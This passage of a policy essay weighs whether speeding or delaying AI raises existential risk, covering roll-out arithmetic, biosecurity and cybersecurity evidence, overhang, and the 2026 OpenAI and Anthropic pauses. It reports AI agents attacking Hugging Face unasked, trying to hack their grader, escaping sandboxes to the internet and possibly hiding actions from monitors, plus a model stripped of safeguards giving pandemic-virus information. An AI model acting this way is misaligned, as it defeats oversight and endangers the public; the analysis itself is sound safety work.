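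The paper illustrates such a pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. The compression matters because people can't think and negotiate ten times as fast. It is as if technology kept its old pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

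The dangers predicted in the paper include engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny armed drones and advanced nanotechnology. Some would come from civilian progress. Robots that could build factories and more robots would make people much richer, but the same factories could produce far more nuclear warheads than exist today. Even a missile shield could start a war, because rivals might attack the country building it before the shield let that country strike them without fear of retaliation.

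Other inventions would make catastrophe less likely. The paper recommends lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light, stocks of protective equipment, and systems for detecting new pathogens. AI might also help countries check that rivals are keeping to a treaty. On balance, the paper predicts that the yearly risk of a global catastrophe will rise significantly for many years. It does not claim that rapid progress is worse overall than progress at the usual rate. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a higher yearly risk could produce a lower total risk if it lasted fewer years.

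### Power in the hands of users

Nielsen thinks the power an AI system gives to anyone, whether its user or itself, is a more basic question than whether people could lose control of it, which discussions of AI risk often focus on. Nielsen argued in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a completely obedient system could do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult.

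Nielsen does not think AI companies can separate useful knowledge from harmful knowledge. Doctors already treat some diseases with altered viruses, for example, and making those treatments safer requires learning what makes a virus more or less harmful. Companies can train AI to refuse dangerous requests, but he expects armed forces and others to want systems without such limits. He also expects those systems to become cheap to build. GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, and four years later many freely available models were far better. He suspects that research on making AI obey can backfire, because it makes AI more attractive to customers, which speeds up its development.

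The argument depends heavily on whether there are "recipes for ruin", Nielsen's term for cheap, simple ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage. They are an extreme case of the black balls in Bostrom's urn. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some, and that AI could reveal recipes that would otherwise take centuries to find or never be found. He admits that this is partly an intuition, which people with different training often do not share. It is also hard to test, because any danger that people can already describe in detail did not take a superhuman intelligence to find.

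AI Impacts gives a related argument that does not require any new recipe. Large projects have needed many workers, and most people refuse to work on mass murder. If AI can do the work, a few people may be enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists, but most members knew nothing of its weapons programmes. The cult killed dozens of people, though its leaders hoped to bring about the apocalypse. AI could supply some of the skill such groups lack. AI Impacts notes that the argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

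History gives some reason for optimism. Over the last four centuries technology has given individuals much more power, yet violence between people has gradually fallen. Nielsen credits institutions and shared norms with much of the decline. When scientists found that chemicals used in refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to replace them. More recently, scientists abandoned their work towards *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They publicly warned that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked.

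The mirror-life researchers could stop because few other people had the skill to continue. If AI gave thousands of people that skill, stopping the work would require all of them to agree, or effective policing. The ozone danger took decades to understand, and the world had enough time. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) says he would have considerable faith in people to solve such problems as they arise if superintelligence were not coming. He worries that AI would speed up the discovery of threats, while many protections need the whole society to act and so move only as fast as its institutions.

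### The time it takes to roll out a defence

For example, suppose people start work on an attack and a defence at the same time. The attack takes 10 years to invent and the defence takes 12. The defence then takes another 3 years to roll out, perhaps because governments have to replace equipment in every hospital. The attack becomes possible in year 10 and the protection is complete in year 15, which leaves five dangerous years.

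Now suppose that AI makes research ten times as fast but does nothing for the roll-out. The attack takes 1 year, the defence takes 1.2, and the protection is complete 4.2 years after the start. That leaves 3.2 dangerous years. If A and D are the years needed to invent the attack and the defence, L is the length of the roll-out and s is how many times faster research becomes, then:

dangerous years = (D − A)/s + L

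Most of the remaining danger comes from the roll-out. Making research a hundred times as fast would only shorten the dangerous period from 3.2 years to 3.02, while shortening the roll-out by one year would cut it to 2.2.

Faster research would also bring dangerous technologies more often. If one arrives every decade and stays dangerous for five years, the world faces one such danger half the time. If one arrives every year and stays dangerous for 3.2 years, the world usually faces about three at once.

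Total exposure still falls. Ten such technologies would create 50 "danger-years" at the old pace and 32 at the new one, counting one danger-year for each year that one danger remains open. If each open danger carries a 0.1% yearly chance of existential catastrophe, the average hazard rate rises from 0.05% to 0.32% a year, but the cumulative risk from all ten falls from 0.05 to 0.032. Humanity's chance of surviving them therefore rises from 95.1% to 96.9%.

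This gain would disappear if governments coped much worse with three dangers at once than with one. Faster research would increase the overall risk if it raised the hazard from each open danger by more than about 56% (5/3.2 ≈ 1.56). Robert Kennedy's remark suggests that rushed decisions could be that much worse, but nobody has measured the effect.

Overloaded institutions might also take longer to finish each roll-out. In the example, they need to roll out three defences at once to keep any from having to wait. If they can manage only two, the ten technologies cause 52 danger-years, slightly more than at the old pace. If they can manage only one, the total is 122, and the last defence is in place more than 21 years after the attack it protects against becomes possible.

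The example also assumes that the defence is harder to invent than the attack. The table shows what happens if it isn't, or if nobody starts work on the defence until the attack exists. The attack always takes 10 years to invent at the old pace, and the roll-out always takes 3 years.

| Work needed on the defence | Dangerous years at the old pace | Dangerous years with research ten times as fast |
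|---|---|---|
| 12 years, starting only when the attack exists | 15 | 4.2 |
| 12 years, starting at the same time | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 years, starting at the same time | 3 | 3.0 |
| 8 years, starting at the same time | 1 | 2.8 |
| 7 years, starting at the same time | 0 | 2.7 |

Faster research helps most when an attack takes everyone by surprise. If people could have invented the defence well before the attack, faster research does harm, because it shortens the time between the invention and the attack but not the time needed to roll out the defence. In the last row, the world would have been fully protected just in time at the old pace.

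AI may also speed up attacks more than defences. If designing an attack becomes ten times as fast but developing the defence, which needs clinical trials, becomes only three times as fast, the attack takes 1 year and the defence takes 4. The roll-out still takes three years, so the dangerous period lasts six years instead of the original five. Developing the defence would have to become at least four times as fast to keep that period from growing.

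Whether total exposure falls over a longer period depends on whether dangerous inventions run out. If they keep arriving every year for a century, and each is as dangerous as before, the chance of surviving the century is about 73%. At the old pace it would be about 95%, but the world would have met only a tenth as many dangers by then and would face the rest later. Faster research is therefore a better bet if it ends a time of perils than if dangerous inventions continue indefinitely.

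Getting AI a year sooner is different from making research faster once AI exists. If the whole cascade starts a year earlier, each dangerous period may be as long as before, but people lose a year in which they could have prepared. Suppose they would have used that year to cut each of the ten roll-outs from 3 years to 2.5. Losing it then adds five danger-years, which at 0.1% risk each comes to 0.5 percentage points. That is about seven times the 0.07 points of background risk per year that Ord's estimates imply. The 0.5-point figure is invented, and if nobody would have used the year to prepare, losing it would add no danger-years.

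*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that faster AI progress today might reduce risk. If companies improve their software now, there will be less room for a sudden leap later, when AI can improve itself. Rapid technological change would start earlier but be less intense at its peak, so institutions would face fewer dangers at once. They would also have less time to prepare, so companies that speed up AI today should not assume they are helping unless the lower peak makes up for the lost time.

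### Evidence from biology

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI assistance. AI did not noticeably help on the main measure, where 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The percentages match 4 successes among 77 people with AI and 5 among 76 without it, so one more success with AI would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial also used AI systems from the middle of 2025, which are much weaker than current ones, and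 its results may not apply to people with scientific training.

AI can supply dangerous information even if beginners struggle to use it. Nielsen describes an experiment in which biologist Kevin Esvelt's group asked volunteers to try to get an AI model to help them obtain a pandemic virus. The original model usually refused. A version without its safeguards, which had cost only a few hundred dollars to remove, gave some volunteers nearly all the key information they needed. The volunteers might have found the same information elsewhere, though more slowly, and the experiment didn't require them to do any laboratory work.

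The two results are compatible because Esvelt's group tested whether AI could provide knowledge, while Hong and colleagues tested whether people could carry out practical tasks with its help. For now, a lack of practical skill seems to stop many people who could obtain the knowledge from using it to cause harm. That protection would weaken if AI became better at teaching laboratory work, or if robots could do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that researchers will automate experiments because experiments would otherwise hold up everything else, so a cascade would give them a strong reason to remove the need for practical skill.

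Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms, by excluding viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The model is very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. Its developers warn that additional training might undo this, and because they have released the model publicly, the exclusion is less useful against determined users than against careless ones.

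Some of the same research has clear medical benefits. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which by one estimate would have taken millions of researcher-years with older methods. Drug designers can use these structures, which should bring some treatments sooner. But a predicted structure is only an early step towards a drug. Somebody still has to find a molecule that works, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. AI speeds up these stages least, so medical countermeasures fit the roll-out example quite well.

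Physical protections may be easier to prepare in advance than medicines, because most of them do not depend on which pathogen appears. Masks, disinfecting lamps and detection systems work against many diseases, including some that nobody has created yet. Governments can therefore start rolling them out before an attack becomes possible. If the roll-out takes three years and starts three years before that point, there is no period when an attack is possible but the protections are not yet in place.

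Such protection would be expensive but possibly affordable. Nielsen compares it with fire safety, on which the United States spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Societies regulate buildings, install alarms and pay fire brigades rather than trying to make matches that can't start a fire. He also says that high-security biological laboratories cost roughly $1,000 a square foot to build, which is close to the price of property in San Francisco. This suggests that rich countries could make ordinary buildings much safer.

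Nielsen expects people to want safeguards once biological disasters become common or severe enough. Fire codes developed similarly, after many fires. But waiting for disasters is a poor way to handle existential risk, because humanity might not survive the first one.

### Evidence from computer security

AI has already found hundreds of *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the software's makers have not yet had a chance to fix. Resilient Cyber's *Week of February 17, 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 in open-source software. Schneier (2026) later reported in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found 271 zero-days in the Firefox browser.

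These figures count discovered flaws, which can help either attackers or defenders. The makers of Firefox can fix a flaw if they learn of it first, but if a criminal finds it first, the makers may not hear about it until after an attack. Keeping a powerful model away from criminals would favour defenders, but probably not for long. According to the same issue of Schneier's newsletter, GPT-5.5, from the rival company OpenAI, was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

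Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that Mythos shifts the advantage towards attackers. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, expects it to benefit defenders. Earlier tools that could serve both sides raised similar fears, including Metasploit, which runs known attacks against a system to test it, and fuzzing, which feeds a program strange inputs until it fails. Saxe believes that each of these tools benefited defenders.

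The history is encouraging, but the earlier tools may have left defenders more time than AI will. Suppose defenders find a flaw 10 days before attackers do and take 5 days to write a fix, which everyone then takes another 20 days to install. Users are exposed for 15 days. If AI makes finding and fixing flaws ten times as fast for both sides, the defenders' head start shrinks to one day and writing the fix takes half a day. Installation still takes 20 days, so users are exposed for 19.5 days, and the speedup has hurt the side that was ahead, as in the roll-out example.

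Faster discovery has an advantage in software that it lacks in biology. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and its makers can search for them before releasing it. If AI helped them remove nearly all of these flaws, attackers with equally good AI would find very few. The gain would be permanent for software that rarely changes, but for software that people constantly rewrite, it would last only if AI helped them find flaws faster than they added new ones.

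The benefit also depends on what kind of software has the flaw. A browser can update itself within days on most people's computers. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment, and the maker of an old industrial controller may no longer exist. Finding the same flaw could therefore make browser users safer while leaving a power station more exposed.

Most computer attacks are not existential risks. Nielsen includes large-scale attacks among possible catastrophes because they could disable electricity grids and supply chains, or interfere with the control of nuclear weapons. Security flaws in an ordinary browser are far less serious, so AI's discovery of them is better evidence of how quickly it can find hidden weaknesses than of how likely it is to end civilisation.

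### AI as a normal technology

If new technologies always take a long time to spread, an AI-driven cascade should be slower than Forethought expects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: *invention* of new AI methods, *innovation* that turns them into products, *adoption*, when one person or organisation decides to use a product, and *diffusion* of the product through society. According to the essay, diffusion is slow where safety is critical. Diffusion can also require companies to reorganise their work and governments to change the law.

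Slow diffusion may not limit harms and benefits equally, since someone can accept that companies will take decades to adopt AI fully and still expect criminals to adopt it quickly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same authors, explains that they use slow diffusion to argue against rapid job losses. They base their case that society can withstand the misuse of AI on the balance between attack and defence.

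The journalist Derek Thompson summarises another part of the view, that arms races between attackers and defenders are normal for new technologies. Locksmiths and lockpickers have always competed, as have the makers of viruses and antivirus software. New technologies also normally go through an early period of dangerous chaos before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. Regulators in those industries learned what to forbid from many separate accidents, but they may not get a second chance with a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe.

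AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" apply to AI progress. The roll-out example shows how much the second claim matters. If AI only doubles the speed of research, each danger lasts four years and a new one arrives every five years. The world then usually faces one danger at a time, and ten dangers cause 40 danger-years instead of 50. Institutions would have a little more to do than before but would probably not be overwhelmed. Someone who accepts the normal-technology view therefore has much less reason to fear the cascade, but also less reason to expect AI to end the time of perils soon.

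The evidence from biology fits this view fairly well. Hong and colleagues found that access to AI did not give beginners much practical ability, and drug trials still take years. Computer security fits it less well, because AI found hundreds of flaws as soon as people used it to look for them, and industries did not have to reorganise first. Organisations are then slow to install the fixes.

This suggests that slow adoption limits protection more than harm. A single group can use AI for an attack without a regulator's approval, while a defence may need millions of people to adopt it. For example, if 90% of computers have the latest security fix, an attacker who tries 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one without it.

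Defenders against a pandemic can succeed without protecting everyone. If each infected person would normally infect three others, a measure that prevents 70% of infections brings that number down to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Defenders would still need most of the protection to be in place before the outbreak or arrive faster than the disease spreads.

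## How the speed of development changes the risk from AI itself

Beckstead left open how much the risk from AI would rise if development sped up. With Ord's figures, having AI a year sooner lowers total risk only if it raises AI risk from 10% to less than about 10.07%.

Almost any useful year of safety research would reduce the risk by more than 0.07 points. But the pace of development also affects who builds AI, how suddenly it improves, and what safety researchers have to study. Some of these effects are reasons to go faster.

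### What researchers can do with the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that slowing AI down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability and spent it on alignment.

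If he is right about 2023, people lost little safety research by reaching today's models quickly. Bostrom's model of when to deploy superintelligence uses a similar idea. He assumes that safety improves at a moderate rate until the system to be deployed exists, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities for safety work. He assumes that safety then improves very rapidly for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, at roughly the earlier rate for several years, and very slowly after that.

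These phases are assumptions, but they show why an extra year of safety work can reduce risk much more at one time than at another. Suppose safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk in a year before the system exists, and 40% in the first year afterwards. If the risk starts at 10%, an extra year beforehand lowers it to 9.5%, while an extra year afterwards lowers it to 6%. Bostrom's advice for many versions of his model is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing a capable system quickly and then pausing before full deployment.

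Hurrying the early stage to make room for a later pause lowers the risk only if somebody does pause. In the example, hurrying the early stage by a year raises the risk by 0.5 points, and a later one-year pause lowers it by 4. If the pause has less than a 1 in 8 chance of happening, hurrying raises the risk on average.

Pausing at the end also leaves time for safety tests. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so it has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing five in a row if nobody improves it in between. Passing all five does little to distinguish a system with a 20% risk from one with a 10% risk, since the first does so about 33% of the time and the second about 59%.

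The tests could be even less reliable if an AI can tell it is being tested. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence is likely to understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, or even how intelligent it is.

The wait could also be unusually dangerous for other reasons. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply when such systems become possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. By then, specialised AI could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, while new medicines would still have to go through trials.

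### When AI speeds up AI research

One reason Amodei gives for now wanting to slow down is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

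His other reason is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the full version, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

Anthropic's own figures provide some of the evidence for a speedup. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI now writes 80% of the company's code.

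Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. If a 16-day project consists of eight days of coding and eight days of everything else, coding eight times as fast shortens it to nine days. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI helps with AI research, but they do not measure how much faster models are improving as a result.

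Even a moderate speedup would be dangerous if safety research did not keep up. Suppose that AI is four years away from a dangerous level of ability, and that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A risk that starts at 10% falls to 6.6% by then. If AI makes work on capabilities four times as fast but safety work only twice as fast, AI reaches the dangerous level in one year. That leaves time for only two years' worth of safety work at the old pace, which reduces the risk to 8.1%.

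The same speedup makes delay more valuable. When safety research runs twice as fast, one more year of delay removes 19% of the remaining risk instead of 10%.

AI can speed up some safety work. When OpenAI set agents to test its own defenses in September 2026, they found previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is a favorable case, because an attempt to break out of a sealed computer system either works or fails. It is much harder to check whether a model has the right goals. An automated researcher that drew conclusions too early, as those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did, might declare a dangerous model safe.

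Anthropic is experimenting with a rule that gives safety work a head start. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

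A fixed wait after each new model slows development only a little while models take months to build, but a great deal if they start to arrive quickly. If the next model takes 120 days to build and each model helps build its successor in half the time, ten generations would take about 240 days. A 14-day wait after each one would raise the total to about 380 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would raise it to between 840 and 1,140 days.

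Nobody knows whether development could speed up like that. The rule also requires somebody to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself.

### Competitors and lawmakers

A company that slows down alone gains the world little time. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead and waits a year, the world gains three months at most, and a rival then decides how carefully to proceed.

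In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that careful companies should stay near the front because they can start a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes responsible practices attractive to its competitors. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

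Amodei also admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. If even the best company's safety practices are far from adequate, as thezvi believes, the improvement in safety doesn't justify the faster race. Amodei's story about recruitment is some evidence that good practices spread, but not that they spread fast enough to make up for the extra speed.

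Companies could more easily slow down together if each could see what the others were doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. To fix this, Amodei proposes that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this, but thezvi says neither has granted the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

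Elon Musk has suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even though research is unlikely to slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would make it harder for criminals to misuse the newest models, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control, because a model can escape while its developers are still training or testing it. The public and its representatives would also know less about the most powerful systems.

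Lawmakers also need time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei: "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". Faster progress brings warnings sooner, and the July incident changed Amodei's own mind within weeks. But as with Collingridge's dilemma, an earlier warning helps little if there is also less time to act on it.

### What builds up during a pause

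Slowing down could also make later progress more sudden. Better AI comes largely from more computing power and better methods. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they will be able to make an unusually large advance when they resume. People call this stored-up potential an *overhang*. Bostrom warns that the resulting leap could be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

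Suppose a model becomes dangerous if its training uses ten times as much computing power as today's largest, and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Without a pause, developers reach that level in about two and a half years. If they pause for a year starting today while the supply of chips keeps growing, they can catch up immediately afterwards and reach the dangerous level on the original date. They would then have a year less experience with intermediate models, without any delay in reaching the dangerous level.

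A one-year pause that began just before AI reached the dangerous level would delay reaching it by a full year. By the end of the pause, however, developers would have about 25 times today's computing power. If they used all of it at once, their first new model would be far beyond the level that safety researchers had been preparing for.

When a pause ended, companies would not have to use all their chips at once. A government strong enough to enforce a pause could probably also end it gradually, by allowing models only slightly larger than the previous ones and requiring tests at each step. Progress after the pause would then be much less sudden, though companies would be impatient to use chips they had already paid for.

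A long pause might also create a smaller overhang than in the example. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models, so they would have less reason to buy them if they believed the pause would last. A pause of a few weeks would not have this effect, and even during a long pause companies would still want chips to run existing models.

Improvements in methods are harder to stop, because a few researchers can make them with little equipment. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers, beyond any government's control. Slowing hardware rather than research, as McAleese prefers, would help with this problem. Waiting periods like Anthropic's would help too, because they slow improvements in methods as well as the training of larger models.

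The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a pause that stops only large training runs, starts early and ends all at once. It is much weaker against a gradual slowdown of the whole development process, which is closer to what Amodei proposes.

### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down.

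One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had released a new version, because nobody knew the error was a security problem. The pause therefore also made other companies' software safer.

The same article reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

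No incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next model. It moved the start of the main training from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks later, and Amodei says it will wait longer if the safety work is not good enough by then. The company wants to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and trains sensitive models on isolated computers. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

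Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, which Amodei admits will offset some of the delay. This is a mild form of overhang, because the company may have better methods in January than it would have used in November.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The blog still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because an investor document mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such documents carry legal risk.

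Both pauses added little time for safety work. If that work removes 10% of a 10% risk each year, 11 days reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points and six weeks by about 0.12. The repairs may have reduced it much more, because a pause lets a company find and fix specific faults before it continues. Moving 100 engineers to safety work would also be useful without any delay, although it would be hard to do without slowing capabilities work.

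Rivals did not stop when OpenAI or Anthropic did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have been working on those models for some time, so the releases are weak evidence of how it reacted to Anthropic. OpenAI says its pause had a "real competitive cost".

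The companies' proposals did move closer together. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he loves technology and technological acceleration but loves people more.

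### Ways for a pause to backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. These include overhang and longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. Beckstead's formula already includes those dangers as background risk.

During a pause, AI development might continue in less cooperative countries or in secret. If the pause exempts national security, development might move from companies to armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. An international agreement to pause could give countries a reason to cheat, or lead to conflict when they accuse each other of cheating. Governments might also enforce the pause with powers so great that they push the world towards totalitarianism.

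A pause could also come too early. People may then conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, or cause a recession that leads people to see the world as a fight over limited resources. Badly written rules could produce paperwork that takes time away from safety work.

The remaining dangers come from calling for a pause, whether or not one happens. Governments might realise how important AI is and compete harder for it. AI companies might unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. Some campaigners could turn to violence, and the subject could become too polarised for sensible policy. If there is no pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who called for one.

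Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and adds that calls for a pause might have good effects, such as more money for safety research. Events in late 2026 provide an early check on a few of the possibilities he raises. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, so the leading companies did not unite against it.

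Governments reacted more as Bostrom feared. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given them some reason to see his proposal as part of a contest, since he wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

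Others object to giving governments the power to slow AI down. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about how to make AI trustworthy but not about how to make the officials who would control it trustworthy. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition. Both are reasons to worry about who enforces a slowdown, but neither is evidence that AI would be safe without one.

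The two sides disagree less about stopping AI development than their public argument suggests. Amodei writes that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but he also calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and he thinks people can build it safely. The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for the means to control the pace, not for a pause. Thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every country, since fear of China would then be no objection.

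### How much a year of delay would help

The effect of a year's delay depends mostly on when it happens and who takes part. The table starts from a 10% risk. As earlier, it uses a 5% reduction in the remaining risk for a year of safety work before the decisive system exists, and a 40% reduction for the first year afterwards. In the last two rows, the leading company shares its safety research with its rival.

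| Kind of delay | AI risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| Early pause, after which developers catch up completely | 10% |
| Early slowdown that delays AI by a full year | 9.5% |
| Every developer waits a year once the system exists | 6% |
| Only the leader waits, and an equally careful rival is three months behind | 8.8% |
| Only the leader waits, and the rival's system is one and a half times as risky | 13.2% |

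In the last row, the delay increases the risk because the less careful company builds its system first. A rival's system would only have to be about 14% riskier than the leader's to cancel the benefit of waiting.

If Ord's estimates are right, the background risk that a year's delay adds is small compared with most of the changes in the table. But nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces existential risk. Beckstead's illustration implies a reduction of 0.125 points a year, while McAleese guesses a full point, eight times as much. Amodei claims that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, which suggests a still larger effect, but he gives no number, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in people believing that AI can be made safe.

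A delay could also backfire, which makes its effect more uncertain. Suppose any attempt at a delay has a 20% chance of going wrong and adding 2 points to AI risk. An early slowdown that would remove 0.5 points if it worked then has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2, or zero. A pause that every developer joins once the system exists would remove 4 points if it worked, so its expected gain is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2, or 2.8 points.

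## How the answer depends on whose interests count

The calculations so far mostly measure how the launch date affects humanity's chance of survival. But the date also matters to people alive today because AI might cure ageing and disease before they die. A delay can improve humanity's chance of survival while reducing these people's life expectancy, so their interest in living longer may favour hurrying even when it makes human survival less likely.

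### Present people and future people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways of judging when superintelligence should arrive. A *person-affecting* perspective considers only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* perspective also considers everyone who might exist later, including people who will be born only if humanity survives.

Thornley explains that person-affecting views appeal partly because no existing person is worse off if we decline to create someone who would have had a good life. On such a view, extinction is terrible for the roughly 8 billion people it kills, but it does not harm people who would have been born later. On an impersonal view, the loss of those later lives is by far the largest part of the harm.

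In a 2013 paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as 100 million lives. About 62 million people die each year. By that estimate, delaying AI by a year would be worthwhile if it lowered total existential risk by that much, even if AI would have prevented every death in the world that year.

If only people alive today count, the same one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by far more to prevent as many deaths as it causes. The 62 million deaths are about 0.8% of the world's population, so the reduction would have to be about 0.8 percentage points.

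On an impersonal view, a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers AI risk by more than the background risk it adds, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year on Ord's figures. The early one-year slowdown in the previous section, which lowered AI risk by 0.5 points, would be worthwhile on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting one. The later pause, which lowered it by 4 points, would be worthwhile on both.

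An impersonal view also doesn't require waiting until AI is perfectly safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of deploying a superintelligence against the protection it would give. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

### Where the 97% comes from

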